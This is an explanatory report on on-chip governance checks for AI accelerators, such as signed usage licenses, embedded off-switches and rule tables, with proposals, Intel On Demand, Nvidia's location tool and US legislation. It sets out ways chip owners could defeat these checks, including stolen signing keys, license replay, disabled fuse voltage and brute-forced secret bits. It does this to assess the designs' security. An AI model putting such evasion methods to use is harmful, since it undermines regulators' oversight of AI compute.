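# Fixed-function license counters and programmable policy engines on AI accelerators

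## What an on-chip governance check does and what it must trust

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units, are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. An on-chip governance check is circuitry or software, inside such a chip or sealed in with it, that lets the chip work only while its use meets an agreed rule. The rule might come from an export license, a national regulation or a treaty.

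Researchers have proposed three broad designs. A license counter is fixed logic that holds an allowance of use, subtracts from it as the chip works, and stops the chip at zero unless a new signed license arrives. A fixed evaluator is logic that nobody can change after manufacture, but it reads its thresholds and actions from a signed rule table. A policy engine is an on-chip processor or interpreter that runs signed programs, so a new rule can arrive as new code. No public record shows a government or manufacturer imposing any of the three on AI accelerators, so most of the evidence about them comes from design papers, simulations and comparable products.

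Regulators are drawn to hardware because it is hard to copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that data and algorithms spread freely, while chips are physical objects from a handful of companies. The paper puts high-end data-center AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at these chips would affect almost no other electronics.

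An on-chip governance check is hard to secure because the chip sits in the building of the party it is meant to constrain. That party controls the chip's power, cooling, network connection and host software, and can open its package with a drill. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, acknowledges that makers of ordinary commercial security features do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

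The chip may also be offline, because the owner has good security reasons to isolate it or wants to avoid the check. The issuer (the regulator, manufacturer or group of states that signs licenses) then cannot rely on a stop command reaching the chip, so it can only decline to renew the license. The size of each license therefore determines how long the owner can keep using the chip after the issuer decides not to renew.

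The rule a chip enforces may change while the chip is in service. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26, and a later order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a doubling time of about six months for the computation used to train frontier models. At that pace, the largest training run grows about a thousandfold in five years, so a threshold fixed in silicon would become about a thousand times smaller relative to the largest run.

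### The parts of a check

First, a circuit measures the chip's activity by counting clock cycles, arithmetic operations, or data sent to other chips. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, and traffic over its links, according to Ansari, but Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. An owner who controls the firmware could presumably falsify the readings.

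The decision is the logic that compares the measurement with the rule. In a license counter, this logic only tests whether a number has reached zero, while in a policy engine it can be any program that fits in memory.

The enforcement point is the circuit the check uses to stop or slow the accelerator, for instance by blocking its arithmetic units or closing its links to other chips. It should be deep inside circuits the accelerator needs to function, because the owner could otherwise bypass the check by cutting the wire that carries its decision.

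Device identity is usually a secret key that only one chip holds, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key. This identity lets the issuer address a license to one chip. Without it, any chip that received a copy of a license could use it.

The signature check tests whether a license or rule came from the issuer. The issuer signs it with a private key, and the chip verifies the signature with the corresponding public key. Verification fails if even one bit has changed. The chip doesn't hold the private key, so an attacker gains nothing by reading out the public key, but one who can overwrite it with their own key can license that chip indefinitely.

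Secure boot applies the same test to software. At power-on, a small program in unchangeable memory verifies the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece verifies the one after it. A purely hardwired license counter has no program to protect this way, but the accelerator around it still loads firmware, so it matters whether that firmware can access the counter.

Secure boot's signature check alone would let the owner reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, because that firmware still carries a valid signature. For rollback protection, the chip therefore stores the lowest version number it may accept and rejects anything lower.

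That stored number has to sit in a monotonic counter, which is memory whose value can only increase and isn't reset when the chip loses power. Licenses need similar protection, because the owner can keep a copy and try to reuse it. One remedy is to number licenses and have the chip reject any number it has already passed. The other is a nonce, a number used only once. The chip generates the nonce, the issuer includes it in the signed license, and the chip accepts only a license that contains it.

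The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and keys whose failure could break the guarantee. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not that reliance is justified. Even for the simplest license counter, it includes the counting circuit, the signature logic, the stored public key, the enforcement point, the factory that made them, the issuer's private key, and the people who guard that private key.

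Most of these parts exist in products. CNAS cites the iPhone, which refuses unauthorized applications, and Google's remote checks that chips in its data centers remain uncompromised. For AI chips, CNAS outlines a hardened security module that combines these functions and would block a chip if its firmware is outdated or its operating license, where one applies, has lapsed. CNAS found that current AI chips have some of the needed components and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to secure the rest. Ansari is less optimistic. He classifies on-chip metering of computation as plausible but lacking a working prototype, and cites an estimate of four further years for sufficiently wide deployment. The two assessments are compatible because the parts are familiar, but nobody has publicly shown that the assembled check can withstand attack by an owner with a laboratory.

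### Covert and overt adversaries

How strong the check must be depends on what the owner has to lose. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. It counts anyone who tries to get around the mechanism as an adversary, including an ordinary company evading a regulation.

A covert adversary benefits only while it goes undetected. Examples are a cloud company subject to domestic law and a state that wants to remain in a treaty while cheating on it. Against such an owner, the chip must show lasting marks of tampering and someone must inspect it, but it need not be impossible to breach. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could suffice where occasional physical inspections are possible. Ansari goes further and treats it as the right general standard, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification of states' nuclear commitments.

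An overt adversary does not care whether anyone notices tampering. For example, a smuggler whose chips are already beyond inspectors' reach has no reason to worry about a broken seal. Against such an adversary, the check must keep working, or the chip must stop working, while the owner attacks it openly and without time pressure. Ansari's standard does not cover this case, and it seems to depend on someone being able to respond to tampering.

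Owners can also move from one group to the other. A state that withdraws from a treaty and stops admitting inspectors keeps the chips it bought as a member, including any whose protection depended on inspections.

Even against an overt adversary, scale gives the defender some help if the check must be defeated separately on each chip. O'Gara and colleagues mention more than 100,000 H100s as a typical cluster for frontier training. If defeating the check took one technician one day per chip, a hundred technicians would need almost three years to finish a cluster of that size. A stolen signing key or a flaw in shared firmware could defeat the check on every chip at once, so the effort needed to repeat a break matters more than the effort needed for the first one.

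### Three rules of increasing difficulty

Three invented rules make the designs easier to compare.

Rule A lets a chip run 10^15 clock cycles per license. At two billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a current data-center GPU, that is 500,000 seconds, or a little under six days. The chip needs to measure only its own clock. The drawback is that every cycle counts the same, whether the chip is forecasting the weather or training a model.

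Rule B lets a chip exchange data with at most 255 other named chips. To enforce this, the check needs the identities of other devices and control over the links between them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypted connections between components as one way to verify how a cluster is put together and, if regulation called for it, to limit its size. A limit on each chip's partners does not by itself limit the size of the cluster, because chip 1 may exchange data with chip 200, which may exchange data with chip 400, and so on. The issuer prevents this by giving all 256 chips in a group the same list.

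Rule C stops any training run once the chips that contributed to it have together performed 10^26 operations. The number comes from the revoked US order, which required developers to report such runs but did not forbid them. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible training rate for an H100, a cluster of 100,000 chips reaches the limit in about 29 days. A closed group of 256 chips under rule B would need about 31 years. Rule B can therefore act as a crude substitute for rule C, although it would also obstruct large jobs unrelated to training.

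Enforcing rule C directly is much harder. Each chip performs only a small part of the run, so the chips must report their shares to one another or to a common ledger, without omissions or double counting. The developer may save the model halfway and resume on different chips months later, so the total must carry over to them. Enforcement also requires identifying which operations belong to training. Ansari reports classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. The users in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised workloads.

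### Expressiveness and trust

One of the two ways the designs differ is in how many different rules they can express. A license counter can express the fewest, since it enforces one rule and the issuer can vary only the amount and the recipient. A fixed evaluator covers the family of rules its designers foresaw. A policy engine can express the most, but its programs cannot act on a quantity that the chip does not measure.

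The other axis is how much must be trusted. A design's position on the first axis does not determine its position on this one. Two proposals that Ansari compares are arranged very differently: one scatters thousands of small license-checking blocks across the chip, and the other, flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a programmable "guarantee processor" in a tamper-protected enclosure. The enclosure leaves the defender with one boundary to harden, but an attacker needs to break only that boundary.

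A simple rule can still depend on a large trusted base. Rule A fits in one line, but if the manufacturer implements it as firmware that reads the H100's existing counters, its guarantee depends on the whole boot chain, all firmware that can write to those counters, and the manufacturer's update keys. Ansari judges this the lowest-cost approach and the weakest against a hostile owner. Hardwiring the counter removes much of that software from the trusted base but leaves the issuer's key, and anyone who steals that key can sign unlimited licenses for every chip that accepts it.

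Some of the trust also moves off the chip. CNAS envisages that an issuer would withhold an operating license from an owner who acquired chips illegally or refused a legally required verification. The chip checks only a signature and a number, while people elsewhere use files and inspection reports to decide whether to grant the license. That may well be the better place for the decision, but the check then also depends on the reliability of those people and of anyone who can pressure them.

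### Practice in December 2026

The kind of check that exists today is location reporting. Nvidia announced a tool named Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, published before the release, described optional software that customers install themselves. The software uses the security functions of recent Nvidia GPUs and estimates location from the communication delay to Nvidia's servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a 10-millisecond round trip means the responding chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by adding delay, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

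On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that they must use it to verify which chips they have and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia put its coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs, a figure that The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) also reported.

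Fleet Intelligence relies on device identity and a kind of measurement, but none of these accounts describes an allowance that runs down or an enforcement point that stops the chip, so it is not a license counter. A GPU in the wrong country produces a suspicious report, or no report, and keeps computing. Nvidia has opposed anything stronger, saying in August 2025 that backdoors and kill switches in chips "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (Taipei Times, 2025). The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the technical worry is sound, because any circuit that can stop a chip is also a target for someone who wants to stop it without permission.

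The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would write location checks into law. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a product has been illegally diverted. It may be software, firmware or hardware, but periodic on-site audits also qualify, so the bill could take effect without any change to a chip. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the audits need not be unannounced and that an owner with warning can move the evidence. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an earlier draft that avoided mandatory kill switches and left performance throttling to later study.

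By 4 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to vote on the package.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsored the Act, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track chips and keep improperly licensed ones from booting. Reuters noted that preventing chips from booting would be technically more complex than tracking them. The Act covers only tracking and, according to Infobae, could not deactivate diverted chips.

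Foster has now returned to the second part. MIT Technology Review published his account on 12 November 2026, under the headline *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling*. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he plans legislation in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs and verification before a chip could connect. He also said that Nvidia representatives had privately called the Act's safeguards feasible, while the company's industry association publicly called them "potentially infeasible". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm the account. The reported remark concerned tracking, so it is not evidence that Nvidia considers operating licenses practical.

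Foster's plan has no published text, so its technical requirements are unclear. A license that a chip must present before connecting would need an issuer, a signature check and an enforcement point, all of which go beyond location reporting. It would not necessarily need a counter, but a chip that is checked once, when it connects, and then runs for years is controlled much more loosely than one that must renew its license every 10^15 cycles.

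## Hardwired usage counters with signed renewals

To enforce Rule A, which allows 10^15 clock cycles per license, a chip only has to recognize a genuine license, reject one it has used before, and stop when the cycles run out. The researcher James Petrie has published two designs that would do this. One is a firmware update for chips that customers already own, and the other is a circuit that manufacturers would have to build into new chips.

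### The 2024 firmware design

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) looked for the simplest form of "offline licensing" that a manufacturer could deploy within a year. The chip needs no network connection, because its owner can request licenses by email or through a web page and load them by hand.

A license is a small file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it grants, the ID of the chip it is for, and its own ID. The regulator signs all three together. Petrie's example license grants 10^15 cycles, the same amount as rule A.

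Once secure boot has verified the firmware, the chip runs a loop of four steps:

1. The chip searches its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a usable license. The device ID must match the chip, the license ID must be higher than any the chip has used, the number of cycles must be reasonable (not negative, for instance), and the signature must verify against the regulator's public key.
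2. If there is no such license, the chip sends an error message and does no computation until one arrives.
3. If there is one, the chip records the license ID in secure memory and then adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. The chip subtracts cycles as it runs. At zero it halts and returns to step 1.

In step 3, the chip records the license as used before it grants any cycles, so that it can first confirm that the record exists. If it granted the cycles first, an owner who could make the recording fail would get the cycles and keep a license that still counted as unused.

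Petrie measures use in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track running time, which is simple to regulate. He also aims only to switch chips on or off, so he doesn't need a finer measure. Chips usually have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer to set limits in floating-point operations, since these measure how much calculation goes into a training run. A cycle counter is cruder because it counts a cycle in which the chip waits for data the same as one in which every arithmetic unit is busy. It also doesn't measure calendar time exactly, because an owner who slows the clock from 1.75 to 1.2 GHz stretches 10^15 cycles from 6.6 days to 9.6.

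Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He thought the work would probably be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish mining from other workloads. He acknowledged that these were rough guesses, because the relevant details of the chips are not public.

He also conceded that physical attacks could defeat the design, but hoped they would be too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates firmware licenses on current chips as very unlikely to be secure against state actors. It suggests that tamper-evident measures such as security cameras may make up for this, but installing them requires physical access to the site.

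### Replay protection and the length of a license

The license ID prevents reuse only if the owner cannot alter the chip's record of past IDs. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for that record because outsiders can usually write to it easily. Signing the record doesn't solve the problem, because the owner can save the signed record before loading a license and restore it afterwards, and the old signature will still verify.

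Petrie therefore proposes storing the count in the kind of memory that holds the minimum firmware version. This memory consists of electronic fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, so the count can only rise. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. Nvidia's public description of the H100 mentions rollback protection, which implies memory of this kind, but Petrie could not determine how much of it is unused.

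If each license burns one fuse, the number of fuses limits the number of licenses a chip can ever use. At an assumed 1.75 GHz, a license for 10^15 cycles lasts about 6.6 days. A hundred fuses then cover about 1.8 years, after which the chip cannot record another license and stops permanently.

The issuer can avoid this by making each license larger. The table shows how long each license must last for the fuses to cover five years of continuous use. The last column applies these license lengths to the 29-day training run in which 100,000 chips would together perform 10^26 operations.

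| Fuse bits available | Length of each license | Cycles per license | Licenses per chip for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days | 9.2 × 10^15 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.8 × 10^15 | 1.6 |
| 276 | 6.6 days | 10^15 | 4.4 |
| 2,000 | 22 hours | 1.4 × 10^14 | 32 |

With 30 fuses, a cluster that had just loaded its licenses could finish the entire run after the issuer stopped signing. An old chip with little spare memory therefore cannot have both a long working life and a short delay before shutdown.

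Restarts also use up fuses in this design, because the chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off and has to burn another fuse when it starts again. Twenty restarts at random moments over five years would waste about ten licenses' worth of cycles, so each license would have to cover about 20 days instead of 18. A hundred restarts would burn all 100 fuses, however many cycles each license granted.

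For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie offers a fallback in which the chip requests a license with a fresh nonce at each start. The chip then needs no permanent record of past licenses, but it can't start until the regulator replies.

### The 2025 embedded off-switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) builds on the nonce and moves the check from firmware into circuitry. Thousands of small "security blocks" sit among the chip's ordinary circuits. Each controls a piece of logic the chip needs, such as an adder, or a switch that sends data left or right according to the first bit of its address. A block with no allowance stops performing its function, which makes the chip's overall results faulty.

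When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block starts the licensing process by generating a 128-bit random number, called a nonce. The number comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably with electrical noise. A small controller on the chip could collect the nonces, and the owner forwards them to the issuer.

If the issuer approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The controller passes each signature back to the block that generated the nonce. The block verifies the signature using ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature algorithm, and a public key fixed in the chip's wiring (mask ROM) at the factory. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.

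From then on the block subtracts one for each operation it performs. To enforce rule A exactly, it would subtract one for each clock cycle instead. A 50-bit register is just large enough, since 2^50 is about 1.13 × 10^15. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working until another license arrives.

A copied license fails because the block has since switched to a new nonce. This protection depends on nonces never repeating. Petrie calculates the risk of a repeat for a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, with each block receiving two licenses a day for five years. That comes to about 3.7 trillion past licenses, although he writes 36 trillion. Even with the larger figure, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10^25.

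The block treats everything outside itself as untrusted, including the controller. A compromised controller could lose or delay licenses, which would stop the chip, but it couldn't forge one.

An issuer can't tell from the random nonce which chip it is licensing, because the nonce carries no chip ID and the block holds no secret that could prove where the nonce came from. As published, the main design would apparently let an approved owner submit nonces from smuggled chips in place of its own, although the issuer would still control how many licenses the owner got. The 2024 license avoids this problem by naming its chip.

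### Size and signing load

Petrie bases his size estimate on a published smart-card processor that handles elliptic-curve signatures with fewer than 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The random number generator adds fewer than 100 gates, and a 50-bit counter might add a few hundred.

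The 0.5% figure is a share of transistors, not a measured area, and Petrie did not lay out or fabricate a complete block. The share of chip area could be a few times larger and still be small. He expects the physical design to be a bigger problem than the area, because engineers must fit thousands of blocks among circuits with strict timing. He suggests placing the blocks where timing is less strict.

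Renewal also creates work for the issuer. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each needs a billion signatures per renewal. If licenses last 6.6 days, the issuer must produce about 1,750 signatures a second. Ordinary servers could probably manage this, but Petrie wants the key inside a hardened signing device and suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it. People could not approve each signature at that rate, so they would presumably approve batches and leave the signing to software.

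The nonces must also leave the data center. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of them per chip, which is consistent with somewhat fewer than a thousand blocks at 16 bytes each; ten thousand blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. He says operators of isolated data centers may worry that someone could hide stolen data in this traffic. The concern is reasonable because encrypted data looks like random numbers.

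### Three variants with different assumptions

The main design fails if someone can predict the random numbers or break the signature algorithm. Petrie proposes mixing in blocks that don't depend on one or the other, so that no single weakness would unlock the whole chip.

One variant replaces the random number generator with a permanent ID and a license counter in each block, which together form the nonce. The block stores its count in antifuses, which start as open circuits and become permanent connections under high voltage. Daily licenses for five years need about 2,000 antifuses per block, or 20 million on a chip with 10,000 such blocks. This variant also ties each license to a known block, so the issuer can refuse to sign for the IDs of missing chips. It relies on the high-voltage source working every time, but Petrie points out that the source is outside the antifuse memory and that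 an attacker may be able to disable it. The count would then stop rising, and the same license would work again.

Another variant avoids public-key cryptography, because a large quantum computer could break the common algorithms and experts are still reviewing the replacements. The factory gives each block a different secret 256-bit key, and the issuer keeps a copy. The issuer uses this key with AES-256 to authenticate the block's random nonce. An attacker could extract the key from the chip. Using a different key for each block limits the damage from any one extraction, but the issuer has to guard all the copies. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the keys would take 320 gigabytes, and anyone who stole them could license all of those blocks.

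The last variant uses no cryptography. Before sale, the factory writes 10,000 secret random bits into each block, and the issuer keeps a copy. The block's nonce specifies 50 positions, and a valid license contains the bits at those positions. Every license reveals some of the secret, so Petrie makes these licenses monthly and allows for 100 of them over five years. At worst they reveal 5,000 bits, half the total. An attacker who had recorded them all would typically know 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25. That takes up to 2^25 guesses, about 33 million, which would take roughly a year with a one-second delay after each guess.

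This figure depends on the details. If the owner can get a fresh nonce after every failed guess, some nonces will happen to select mostly known bits, and with half the secret revealed, the expected search falls to about 1.8 million guesses, or three weeks. In practice, the bits selected by different nonces would overlap, so 100 licenses would reveal about 3,900 bits rather than 5,000, and the expected search would again take about two years. The variant can therefore support only a limited number of licenses, which the issuer must not exceed.

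### What each design trusts

Both designs enforce one fixed rule, but they differ in how much else has to work.

The firmware design depends on everything the manufacturer signs. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and only the manufacturer's signature protects it there. An employee who secretly added a modified version, or a thief with the manufacturer's signing key, could replace the regulator's key or remove the check. A release with an accidental flaw could do the same damage, because chips can keep running it until they raise their minimum version.

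That dependence also lets the manufacturer repair the firmware design. If someone steals the regulator's private key, the manufacturer can issue firmware with a new public key and block the old version. Petrie also expects that a later update could add finer controls, so the manufacturer can still change the rule.

The circuit design does not rely on firmware. Its many blocks make a physical attack take more work, although each block still has to be correct. Petrie fixes the public key in the wiring because a key written after manufacture could be wrong, either accidentally or deliberately.

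The drawback is that nobody can replace the key. If the private key leaks, whoever has it can license those chips for as long as they work. If the issuer loses every copy, the chips stop permanently once their allowances run out. Petrie proposes encrypted backups in several places, joint control of the key, and different keys for different batches of chips. These measures make a leak or loss less likely or limit how many chips it affects, but they don't let the issuer recover a chip whose key has leaked.

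The firmware version could in principle reach existing chips in months, but the circuit requires manufacturers to design a new generation of chips, and older ones would stay in use for years after that. Petrie presents the firmware version as a first step toward better hardware. License requests, approvals and file formats could stay the same when the hardware changes, so regulators could build the administrative side first.

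### What a counter cannot do

An issuer can stop a chip only by declining to renew its license, so owners have a reason to stockpile licenses. The firmware design even encourages a small reserve, because a chip with several stored licenses can keep running without interruption. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that licenses have been used before issuing more. The chip would sign a report of the licenses it has used, and the issuer would withhold the next license until an earlier one was used up.

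A reserve of one license is still significant. With 6.6-day licenses, an owner who has just loaded one and holds another can run for 13 days after the issuer refuses to renew. With the 18-day licenses that suit a chip with 100 fuses, the owner can run for 37 days, which is longer than the 29-day training run.

The embedded off-switch makes hoarding licenses harder. An owner can't collect them for nonces that the blocks have not generated yet. The owner could still build up a large allowance by renewing early and often, if the issuer kept signing, but that allowance would be lost whenever the chip lost power.

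This protection makes power cuts more serious. After an outage, a data center with stored license files could restart by itself, while one with embedded off-switches would need new signatures for every block on every chip. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, to give operators who lose the network time to arrange a satellite link or send a drive by courier. But a long license doesn't help after a power cut, because the cut resets every allowance to zero. An isolated site with unreliable electricity would have to wait for a courier after each outage before it could restart.

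The chip could keep its balance through a power cut if it had memory that it could rewrite freely but the owner could not. Fuses are a poor substitute, because a balance has to fall as well as rise and each fuse can record only one step. Petrie leaves this memory out of his minimal design and accepts that cycles are lost when the power is cut.

A counter also measures only quantity. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one rule A license covers about 2.3 × 10^20 operations, regardless of what the chip uses them for or how many other chips it works with.

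Petrie's application form could require the owner's identity, location and purpose before the issuer signs a license. Under the scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, issuers could tie renewal to a chip's reports of its activity or location. An owner who gives a false purpose still gets the full 10^15 cycles, and the issuer's only remedy is to refuse the next license.

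### Intel On Demand

Intel has sold processors with a related kind of lock. Intel On Demand, originally Software Defined Silicon, let customers pay to activate features already built into fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. These were mostly specialized circuits for tasks such as compression, encryption and moving data. According to Intel's product page, customers could buy a permanent activation or pay for what they used.

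The procedure resembles the 2024 firmware design. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* describes the steps for one of the company's servers. The customer orders a feature, receives a code by email, and enters it on a website with the processor's unique number. The website generates an activation key for that processor, and the customer installs it and power-cycles the server. Customers with several keys must install them in the order they acquired them, much as Petrie's chip accepts only increasing license IDs.

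According to the Linux kernel (2022) documentation, the customer first writes a certificate to the processor's non-volatile memory. The processor then uses the certificate to verify the activation file, and a valid file changes the processor's configuration. A full restart completes the activation.

Intel (2022) documented several parts that a license counter needs. Each license has its own 64-bit ID and the processor's number. The stored count of licenses only goes up. The processor limits how many licenses it will process and how many failed attempts it will allow before a restart. It also reports when its license memory has reached 50, 75 and 90% of its update limit, so Intel faced a version of the fuse problem. Outside software can request signed measurements of the license and usage records, which are similar to the proof of use that Petrie recommends as a safeguard against stockpiling.

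The meter, however, counts upward, by default in seconds, with one total for the processor's powered-up time and others for individual features. Intel's documentation doesn't describe a prepaid allowance that runs down or a feature that stops at zero. The meter is closer to an electricity meter that the supplier reads for billing than to a prepayment meter that cuts off the supply. The lock covered only optional features, so a server without a license still worked.

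Such a system can rely heavily on the issuer's records. For example, Lenovo's instructions for replacing a faulty processor tell the customer to enter the old and new processor numbers on a website, which generates a new key, but they include no step that erases the license from the old processor. That is reasonable when the old part is broken and the licensed feature is a compression circuit, but an issuer of AI chip licenses would want proof that the old chip no longer works.

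Intel appears to have abandoned the program. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, citing the Linux news site Phoronix, reported that Intel had archived the project's public code repository in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the later Xeon 6 processors lack the feature. Both outlets inferred from this evidence that the program had ended, and neither cited an announcement by Intel.

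On Demand is good evidence that a large manufacturer can build signed, per-chip licensing into a server processor and support it through ordinary resellers. It is weak evidence about security, because a customer who broke the lock would have gained only a few extra features, while the owner of a locked AI cluster would gain the use of the whole cluster. The main complaint Tom's Hardware reports is that customers had to pay again for circuits already in the processors they had bought.

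## Fixed rule evaluators with signed tables

Unlike a license counter, a fixed evaluator lets the issuer change a rule's thresholds and actions by signing a new table instead of putting new code on the chip.

Few published proposals for AI chips treat a fixed rule evaluator with signed tables as a separate design. O'Gara and colleagues come closest with an "adjustable cap", under which each chip limits how many other chips it communicates with and only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can approve a new limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions a parameter file whose values could change within a set range, but its list of requirements begins with the ability to run general-purpose logic. The table format and worked example below are therefore assembled from known components rather than taken from a published design.

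### How the evaluator works

A table is an ordered list of rows. Each row names a measured field, a comparison, a threshold and an action, such as "if the chip has run at least 10^15 cycles since its last license, stop". The evaluator checks the rows in order, carries out the action of the first row whose comparison is true, and ignores the rest. If no comparison is true, it carries out the table's default action.

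Let x be the current measurements and Cᵢ(x) the comparison in row i. The evaluator finds the smallest i for which Cᵢ(x) is true and carries out that row's action, aᵢ. If no comparison is true, it carries out the default action.

This procedure always ends, because a row cannot send the evaluator back to an earlier row. A table with n rows needs at most n comparisons. At one comparison per clock cycle and two billion cycles a second, 16 rows take at most 8 nanoseconds.

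Rows also cannot store anything for later, so a rule can depend on past events only if a measuring circuit already counts them. For example, the evaluator could not enforce a limit of three refused connections a week unless the designers had built a counter of refused connections that resets weekly.

When a new table arrives, the chip verifies the issuer's signature and uses a monotonic counter to reject older versions. It then checks that every value lies within limits fixed in the circuit. If any check fails, the chip keeps its current table.

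### A table for rules A and B

Two rows can express both rule A (10^15 clock cycles per license) and rule B (links to at most 255 other named chips):

| Row | Measured field (8 bits) | Comparison (8 bits) | Threshold (64 bits) | Action (8 bits) | Level (8 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cycles since the last valid license | At least | 10^15 | Stop arithmetic and close all links | None |
| 2 | Unlisted chips connected or requesting a link | At least | 1 | Refuse or close those links | None |
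| Default | | | | Run normally | |

Licenses remain separate messages, and each valid one resets the cycle count to zero. The count starts at its highest value at power-on, so the owner can't gain extra cycles without a new license by restarting the chip. These two rows don't use the level byte, but an action that slows the chip would need it to specify by how much.

Row 2 depends on a lookup circuit. Another chip requesting a link first proves its identity with its secret key. The circuit then searches a signed list of the group's 256 chips for that chip's ID and counts the chips it can't find. The row compares only that count with its threshold, but the search can take up to 256 further comparisons.

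The whole file takes about 4 kilobytes:

| Part | Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Format number (16 bits), table version (32), number of rows (8), default action (8), length of the chip list (16) | 10 |
| Rows | Two rows of 96 bits | 24 |
| Chip list | 256 IDs of 128 bits | 4,096 |
| Signature | 512 bits, the size of an ECDSA signature with a 256-bit key | 64 |
| Total | | 4,194 |

A table for rule A alone would take 86 bytes. The list makes up almost all of the rest. A bare limit on the number of partners, like the adjustable cap, would fit in a single 12-byte row but would not limit the size of the cluster.

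### Why rule C does not fit

Rule C's limit of 10^26 operations per training run needs 87 bits, but the table's threshold field has only 64. The designers could count in units of a trillion operations instead, which would reduce the threshold to 10^14.

The bigger problem is that each chip can count only its own operations, so it has no total to compare with the threshold. The issuer could divide the limit among an expected 100,000 chips and stop each one after 10^21 operations, or about 29 days of training. But an owner with 200,000 chips could then perform twice the permitted total, and a chip that spent those 29 days on many small unrelated jobs would stop unnecessarily.

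To find the real total, Petrie and Aarne propose keeping a separate record for every source. They estimate that the records for a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which is about 7,000 times the size of the whole file for rules A and B. They intend the method for a programmable guarantee processor.

If the designers built this accounting into the chip as fixed circuits, rule C would become a single row: "if the run's total is at least 10^14 trillion-operation units, stop". The issuer could raise or lower the limit by signing a new table, but it could not change how the circuits decide which work belongs to the run, so a training method the designers hadn't anticipated might go uncounted.

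### What the designers must settle before manufacture

An 8-bit field code allows 256 measured fields, but each code is useful only if a circuit supplies its measurement. Petrie and Aarne list several sources of evidence about a chip's work: the contents of its memory, the instructions it receives, its network traffic, its performance counters and its power use. An evaluator that only compares numbers could use the last two almost directly. To use the others, it would need dedicated circuits that reduce them to numbers, such as bytes sent per second.

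A designer could easily omit a necessary field, such as one needed to replace a broken chip securely. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how an issuer could securely update the list of permitted chips for such a replacement. With a signed table, the issuer replaces the old chip's ID with the new one and sends the table to the whole group. But if the old chip still works, the owner could load the new table on only half the group. The old chip would stay linked to one half while the new chip linked to the other, giving the group 257 members. To prevent this, each chip would have to refuse links to chips with a different table version, which it can do only if the designers included the other chip's table version as a measured field.

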